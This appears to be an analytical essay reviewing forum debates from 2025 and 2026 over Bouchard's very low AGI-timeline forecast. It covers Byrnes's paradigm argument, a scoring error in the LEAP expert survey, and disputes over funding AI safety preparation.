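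Bouchard replied that the analogy with LLMs failed whether or not they lead to AGI. If they do, seven years had already passed without AGI, and people who expected it to take another two to seven were implying a total of nine to fourteen. If they don't, their history shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that enough can happen to produce AGI.

Byrnes thought Bouchard had retreated from the strong claim that a new paradigm has an extremely low chance, say under 10%, of going from obscure papers to AGI within seven years, to the weak claim that the chance is not overwhelming, say under 90%. He accepted the weak claim but said her post needed the strong one and gave no reason for it. He would start at about 50-50, since some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

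That starting point is weak because LLMs developed unusually fast and, by Byrnes's own account, did not reach AGI, so they can't show how long a paradigm that does would take. But he could have made his objection with a figure far below 50%.

### Bouchard's comparisons

Bouchard denied having retreated but called it "a reasonable complaint" that she hadn't supported her claim. She said the analogy had not persuaded her because she already knew how fast AI had progressed since 2012. Her view was "just an intuition" from watching AI and, to some extent, other fields. She then offered a slower example. By her dates, it took 41 years to get from the invention of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, in 1970 to AlexNet, the image-recognition system that showed how well it could work, in 2011. (AlexNet actually appeared in 2012.) She added that unusual ideas attract little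 funding, so whoever wrote the crucial paper might have had to move on to other work.

Two days later she discussed Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, Turing Award winners who each have a plan for reaching AGI without scaling LLMs. In 2024 LeCun said that his would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which is at least twelve years from the 2022 paper that set it out. Sutton, whose plan also dates from 2022, gave a 25% chance that researchers would "understand intelligence" by 2030, though Bouchard wasn't sure whether he meant building AGI by then. She regarded both figures as ambitious goals rather than forecasts, and pointed to the many AI predictions that had already failed.

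LeCun's estimate supports her view that such programmes take a long time, but Sutton's fits it poorly. As Byrnes noted, Sutton doesn't seem to think AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely. Even if he is far too optimistic, one would have to divide his 25% by 250 to get one in a thousand.

Byrnes also cited Wilbur Wright as an expert who was too pessimistic. Wright once guessed that he was 50 years away from flying, and he flew two years later. Someone in 1900 could have pointed to a long list of failed predictions about aeroplanes, concluded that the next one would fail too, and been wrong by 1903. The example shows that a run of failed predictions is a poor reason to be nearly certain that the next one will fail, though a single case can't show how often experts are too pessimistic.

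### Where to start the clock

Byrnes distinguished between the first obscure paper in a line of research and the last. He agreed that it takes far more than seven years to get from the first one to AGI, but he disputed that it takes that long from the last one, after which the results are too impressive for the work to stay obscure. So the paradigm that leads to AGI might already be ten or more years old, with only a few specialists aware of it.

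Bouchard's own example fits this pattern rather well. Backpropagation spent decades on the margins of AI, and neural networks took over the field within a few years of AlexNet. Byrnes's version is a good reason to doubt a confident "no", but it doesn't help in guessing a date, because nobody can tell which obscure paper is the last until afterwards.

On 19 October titotal questioned whether the next paradigm would have the head start Byrnes expected. titotal argued that developers had presumably optimised much of today's software for today's paradigm, and that a different one would run into its own bottlenecks. titotal compared Byrnes's reasoning to arguing in 2020 that LLMs should be instantaneous because engineers had put so much work into Google searches. Byrnes agreed that some tools would not carry over, but said tools built for "big data" and cloud computing in the early 2010s had later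 helped deep learning. Bouchard accepted this for general-purpose tools but doubted that PyTorch, a software library for deep learning, would be much use outside it. The head start is therefore probably smaller than Byrnes first suggested. His main argument does not depend on it, because LLMs made their progress in seven years starting from the tools of 2018.

### The number she had not given

On 21 October Byrnes wrote that if Bouchard had said "<20%" instead of "<0.1%", he wouldn't have bothered replying. She answered the next day that her 0.1% was for AGI arriving within seven years by any route. She had never given a number for a new paradigm getting from conception to AGI, and had only called it "extremely unlikely". She added that the overall chance also depended on whether anyone had already conceived the right paradigm, which seemed to her "basically unknowable".

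She was right about what she had written, but the correction doesn't rescue her forecast. Let q be the chance that the right paradigm already exists, and r the chance that, if it does, it leads to AGI within the seven years. AGI could also come in other ways, so

q × r ≤ P(AGI within seven years) < 0.001.

For the product of q and r to be below one in a thousand, r has to be below 1% if q is 10%, and q has to be below 0.5% if r is 20%, the figure Byrnes would not have disputed. Bouchard had called q unknowable and based her view of r on intuition. When Byrnes suggested that someone might have discovered the right paradigm ten years ago, she replied, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?" Someone that unsure about both numbers can't be confident that their product is so low. Bouchard had also cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that predicting the content of new science amounts to creating it,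 which counts against confident pessimism as much as confident optimism.

Their exchange ended with that reply. The progress of LLMs in 2026 doesn't directly test Byrnes's argument, because he was discussing what might happen if LLMs do not lead to AGI, and better LLMs can't show how quickly something else would develop. If LLMs do lead to AGI, he was wrong about them, and her forecast is in doubt for a different reason than the one he gave.

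LLMs could make AGI arrive sooner indirectly, by helping researchers find and develop a new method. In November 2025 Bouchard dismissed this possibility, arguing that any AI able to do AI research would already be close to AGI, so it could not speed up AGI's arrival. Her argument now looks too strict, because by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies while still falling short of her standard for reliability. Lorica reports that Pachocki thought AI could contribute to a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. Those algorithms would mostly improve LLMs, however, and it is much less clear how much AI would speed up work on a paradigm that few people are pursuing.

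## How much confidence was justified, and what probability is enough to act on

Byrnes had complained in October that Bouchard was too confident. On 13 November 2025, David Mathers made the same complaint and cited a survey. His employer, the Forecasting Research Institute, had just published results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The panel had considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the fastest, the "rapid scenario", AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. It writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or months, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. Mathers told Bouchard that the median estimate of this scenario's probability was 23%.

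Mathers granted that the rapid scenario might fall short of AGI, but thought that people who gave it a 23% chance by 2030 were unlikely to give AGI by 2032 less than 0.1%. As far as he remembered, he had given the scenario 2–3% himself as a superforecaster, and he guessed that real AGI was about 25 years away. Bouchard put the rapid scenario far below 1 in 10,000. She said she literally thought it more likely that John F. Kennedy was still alive, and Mathers pointed out that Kennedy would be 108.

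They also disagreed about whether she should change her number before she had read the survey. Mathers thought hearing about it was enough, unless she believed he was mistaken or the institute was incompetent. Bouchard worried about "information cascades", in which people keep revising their views towards one another's and end up counting the same evidence many times. She compared the argument to debating each other's guesses about whether there was peanut butter in the cupboard, when they could just look. Mathers was right that second-hand reports of expert opinion are evidence, but their weight depends on what the experts were asked, and Bouchard's caution soon proved justified.

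### What the panel had answered

Bouchard found the report the next day and criticized it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025). She mainly objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios assumed a lot of progress. In "slow progress", AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no slower option, which she thought could bias their answers towards faster progress. She also complained to Mathers that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, although the institute had reweighted them to 12%, and that only about 45% of the experts had technical expertise in AI.

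Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that the question was which scenario matched best, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. He thought most of what that scenario described was close to what AI could already do. Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, said some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The commenter tobycrisford found that "crazy" and suggested adding a bottom option in which AI had not improved significantly since 2025.

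To show how much wording could matter, Bouchard cited an earlier study by the same institute. People who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in odds, with examples such as lightning strikes for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million. The gap is a good reason to distrust surveys about very small probabilities, but it also casts some doubt on Bouchard's own forecast, which she had explained by comparing AGI with long-shot presidential candidates.

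Tereick's view of the slow scenario has held up better than Bouchard's. In December 2025, Bouchard put its chance at significantly under 0.1%. Her best evidence concerned household robots, which even forecasters on Metaculus, an optimistic forecasting site, did not expect to be reliable until mid-2032. But by late 2026 the best models were doing day-long software tasks, and in mathematics they had gone well beyond the scenario, in which AI only rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.

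Her other discovery was a stronger reason to doubt the 23% figure. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. These are different quantities, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from a 55% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through an example with a panel of 57. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 49 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 to choose it even if it doesn't. The survey's scoring rule penalizes squared errors, so the expert should predict the average number of votes:

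0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 panellists, or 37% of the panel.

(titotal rounds this to 20 panellists, or 35%.) An expert who believes rapid progress has a 23% chance should therefore give a much higher answer. Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would be predicting about 13 votes, which implies they thought rapid progress almost impossible. Few respondents can have reasoned like this in the middle of a long survey. Mathers admitted that he had misread the question, and titotal suspected that many others had simply given a probability. If so, the 23% may be close to what they believed, but nobody can tell whether it is.

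By 2 December the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected both the report and the Forum post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended asking about votes because a vote count gives a definite result to score forecasters against. Ezra Karger, who worked on the report, said the error had no large effect on its five main findings. Mathers wrote that Bouchard had changed his mind "quite a lot". She had shown that the 23% was poor evidence of what experts believed, but not that they agreed with her. Mathers was himself sceptical about the rapid scenario, but his estimate of about 2.5% was 250 times her upper limit.

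### What January 2031 could settle

Bouchard told Mathers that their disagreement might never be resolved. Even if AI had made only modest progress by January 2031, people could still argue about whether it had been more reasonable to be 97–98% or 99.99% confident that the rapid scenario would not happen.

The arithmetic supports her. Take 2.5% as Mathers's forecast and 0.01% as hers. If the scenario fails to occur, the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each forecast made the outcome, is

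0.9999 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 1.03.

If the scenario does not occur, someone who started out evenly split between the two forecasters would end up only 50.6% in favour of Bouchard. It would take about 119 independent scenarios like this one, all failing to occur, to favour her by 20 to 1. If the scenario does occur, the evidence favours Mathers by 0.025 ÷ 0.0001 = 250 to 1, and the same person would end up 99.6% in his favour.

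Bouchard had far more to lose by being wrong than to gain by being right. Her 0.01% estimate could still be right, but she would need strong reasons for it in advance, because the outcome could do little to confirm it. A commenter called Jason noticed a similar problem with betting. If a judge has a 2% chance of ruling wrongly on whether AGI exists, that risk is 200 times the 0.01% chance of AGI.

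Bouchard thought such differences hardly mattered for discussion, because anyone who said "less than 1%" could move on to the technical questions she wanted to talk about. The differences matter much more to someone deciding how to spend money, since preparing for an event is worth 250 times as much at a probability of 2.5% as at 0.01%, other things being equal.

### Experts who called it "unlikely"

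In April, Bouchard had also pointed to a survey of 475 people in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia, and a fifth were students. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

calebp had guessed, before seeing the source, that he wouldn't consider many of these people experts. He then argued that Yann LeCun, whom she also cited, was unusual, and that most AI researchers who had won a Turing Award or served as chief scientist at a leading company were far more optimistic about language models. Both ways of choosing experts have obvious problems. Senior people at AI companies know the newest models best but have money and reputations riding on them, while a broad academic survey includes many people who don't work on LLMs.

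In the December thread, the commenter Mjreard accepted the 76% figure but disputed its meaning. Mjreard thought that "unlikely" suggested a probability above 10%, since respondents could also have chosen "very unlikely". Mathers answered that people attach very different numbers to such words. Jason added that the result was consistent with most respondents putting the probability above 10%, but didn't show that they did.

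The survey question also gave no date and covered only scaling. A respondent could call scaling very unlikely to work and still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2030. The survey is decent evidence for Bouchard's view of scaling in early 2025, but it can't support a forecast that the chance of AGI by 2030, by any method, is under one in a thousand.

### Preparing for something unlikely

Mjreard thought a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that fundamentally changes society) within the decade was enough to justify the resources effective altruists were devoting to it, which Mjreard estimated at only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. Byrnes had argued for a lower threshold in October, writing that a 10%, 1% or sometimes even smaller chance could justify work on a threat. He pointed out that nobody defends putting a space heater next to the curtains on the grounds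 that a fire isn't guaranteed.

Bouchard replied that her post was about when AGI would arrive, and that when to prepare was a separate question. She said someone might have good reasons to start 50 or 100 years ahead. Byrnes agreed with starting early, but thought readers would take her post to imply that the work was not urgent. He objected to waiting until AGI seemed near, because nobody would know how much time was left or how much they needed. He guessed that once a new kind of AI became obviously impressive, there would be zero to two years left.

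In December Bouchard argued against preparing for AGI now. She thought nobody knew enough about how it would work to prepare usefully, and that the same money would achieve vastly more once they did. She asked Mjreard how much to spend on defence against aliens, given that the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb saw a 30–40% chance that alien probes had entered the solar system. Mjreard called the comparison bad faith, arguing that physics gives good grounds for thinking an alien invasion very unlikely, whereas nobody knew where AI progress would stop. Mjreard added that most of the preparatory work consisted of testing current models, studying their internal workings and researching controls on computing power.

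By February 2026 she was comparing AGI safety work to paying philosophers in the 1920s to prevent social media addiction. This is her best argument against early spending, because it could hold even if AGI were fairly likely. But it assumes that AGI will be very unlike today's models. If there is a 10% chance that LLMs will lead to AGI, research on LLMs is useful preparation for the cases where they do. So her two questions are less separate than she suggested, because her confidence that LLMs are a dead end supports her answer to both.

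Arepo challenged the 10% rule without relying on Bouchard's forecast. He said the rule should also account for how likely AI was to arrive later, how likely other catastrophes were, and how much lasting harm those catastrophes would do. He considered it reasonable to put the risk of other catastrophes at 1–2% a year, and the long-term harm from a collapse of civilization at nearly half that from extinction.

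At 1–2% a year, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in ten years is about 10–18%. If each is half as bad as extinction, this is equivalent to a 5–9% risk of extinction. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of transformative AI and, to use an invented figure, a one-in-five chance that it would then cause extinction. The extinction risk from AI is then 2%, which is smaller than the risk from the other dangers. Deciding where the next dollar should go also requires knowing how much money could reduce each risk, so a 10% chance of transformative AI is clearly not enough by itself to settle the question.

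The focus on AI was already harming other work. Denkenberger, who is associated with ALLFED, a charity that prepares for global food catastrophes, reported that the charity had needed to shrink and that several other organisations had switched almost entirely to AI. Bouchard called this "deeply disturbing".

Preparation can also do harm. Arepo worried about proposals for an arms race with China, sabotage of rivals' AI projects and airstrikes on data centres. Mjreard answered that very little EA money went to the people making these proposals. David T gave a less dramatic example, a legal pause that holds back medical research by stopping AI that would never have become dangerous. He also observed that donors had funded both a "charity" that went on to speed up AI development and lobbyists who wanted to stop it. The two donations could hardly both have been good ideas, and both may have been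 mistakes. The case for acting on a small probability is strongest for work that costs little and that people are unlikely to regret, such as testing models, and much weaker for drastic measures.

### Whether the community was reasoning badly

Bouchard also thought the forecasts came from an unhealthy community. In April she had described the people promoting near-term AGI as insular, closed to criticism, and "a group of people just saying increasingly small numbers to each other". Greg Colbourn found this very uncharitable, given the detailed research behind *AI 2027*.

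Byrnes answered with what he had seen at the EA conference in the Bay Area. Practically everyone he talked to wanted to know why he thought LLMs would not become AGI, and he got tired of explaining it. Several newcomers had never considered the possibility, but most of the others quickly offered substantive counterarguments. He also noticed that people who gave a 10% or 20% chance to some completely different kind of AI mostly thought as if the chance were zero, and admitted that he did this too. His report is one person's impression, but it suggests that people can state reasonable uncertainty and then forget it when they plan, which is a subtler problem than intolerance.

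Both sides could cite the LEAP episode in their favor. Bouchard said readers had dismissed and downvoted her criticism, and that one of the errors would probably have gone uncorrected without titotal's help. tobycrisford and Mathers both asked people to stop downvoting her for finding a real mistake. But the institute corrected its report within three weeks, and her post had 39 points in the archived copy.

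In December Jason separated two complaints that Bouchard tended to run together. Effective altruists might be giving AI too much priority because AGI was remote, or their reasoning about AI might have got worse since ChatGPT, even if the priority was right. He thought these problems needed different remedies. Bouchard replied that both required re-examining the evidence afresh, and blamed much of the poor reasoning on LessWrong. Mathers, who had been in Oxford when the movement began, thought its interest in AI owed more to the philosopher Nick Bostrom than to LessWrong, and that Oxford people had been much more cautious about dates. He noted that as late as 2022 MacAskill was citing an estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036. People who prioritized AI safety at those odds did not need to believe that AGI was imminent.

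Linch thought this history missed the point. He argued that effective altruists considered AGI reasonably likely because the best available evidence supported it, and that people with their aims would have reached much the same view by 2025 without LessWrong or Bostrom. He said "anybody capable of reading graphs" could see that AI was growing fast. Bouchard replied that some of the popular graphs were invented and that others, including METR's, did not measure progress towards AGI. She added that one can ask how someone came to believe in evolution without implying that evolution is false. She was right, but Linch was also right that explaining where a belief came from does not refute it.

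### The bubble and the slipping dates

Bouchard hoped that the crash she predicted in AI investment would prompt the kind of soul-searching that followed the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor. She thought the crash could come in six months or in three years. Mathers objected that AI companies could be worth a lot without building AGI. She agreed, and said the analysts whose reports she had read expected only ordinary products, such as better customer support. But she argued that if AI could not deliver even those, AGI must be far away. She compared this to how a computer that can't play chess is clearly not close to AGI, even though one that can, like IBM's Deep Blue, may not be close either.

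The asymmetry is sensible, but a crash could have other causes. Companies might build too many data centres, or compete until nobody made a profit, while the technology kept improving. David T pointed out that the internet kept growing after many overambitious companies failed. The philosopher Richard Chappell added that a crash would not show that precautions had been unreasonable, just as a win by a candidate given a 40% chance does not show that the forecaster was bad.

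A year later the crash had not come. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in October Bouchard shared an article in which two economists asked whether a valuation of $2 trillion was reasonable. A valuation that high is compatible with a bubble, but Bouchard's December 2025 claim that generative AI could do little of practical value for businesses is harder to maintain. Anthropic's revenue grew 112-fold between 2023 and 2025, according to its filing for the stock market listing, and Reuters reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

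Bouchard had also complained that forecasters kept postponing AGI. During 2025 the Metaculus forecast slipped from 2030 to 2033, and she joked that at this rate it would reach 2057 by 2033. She accepted that revising a forecast is fine, but thought repeated delays should make people rethink their assumptions. She compared the delays to Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving Teslas.

In 2026 the trend reversed and the forecast dates began to move earlier. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026), a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that an AI company would value more than all of its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In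 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. An AI that replaces researchers might also fail Bouchard's strict test for AGI. But if it was a warning sign for people with short timelines when their forecast dates slipped,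 a sharp move to earlier dates should count against a forecast of 0.01%.

### Her position in 2026

When Linch asked in December 2025 whether she would bet on her forecast, Bouchard said she would gladly take the "free money", but worried about the law and about getting people to pay. In 2026 she avoided these problems by offering small charity bets in *Invitation for bets*. Besides the one on driverless cars, she offered bets that AI was in a bubble, that AGI would not arrive within five to ten years, and that Anthropic's growth would slow. The offers were still open in July. In October she proposed a $20 bet that Anthropic's revenue in 2027 would be under $257 billion, half of what it would be if its growth continued at the same rate. People who replied discussed the figures but did not take the bet. It would be a poor test, since Reuters had reported that Anthropic expected only $190–200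 billion in 2028.

Bouchard also continued to criticise research standards. In May 2026 she proposed that EA organisations pay experts to review their drafts, and on 5 October she published "The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI", which received 14 points and eight comments on the Forum.

In the October discussion of Anthropic, a commenter, apparently Bouchard, wrote that LLMs are important in coding and in some kinds of mathematical research. That is a real shift from her claim a year earlier that they had never produced a correct new idea. The commenter considered these fields niches that happen to suit LLMs, and asked why AI research should be automated when simpler jobs such as translation had not been. One answer is that AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so it resembles those niches much more than it resembles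 most other jobs.
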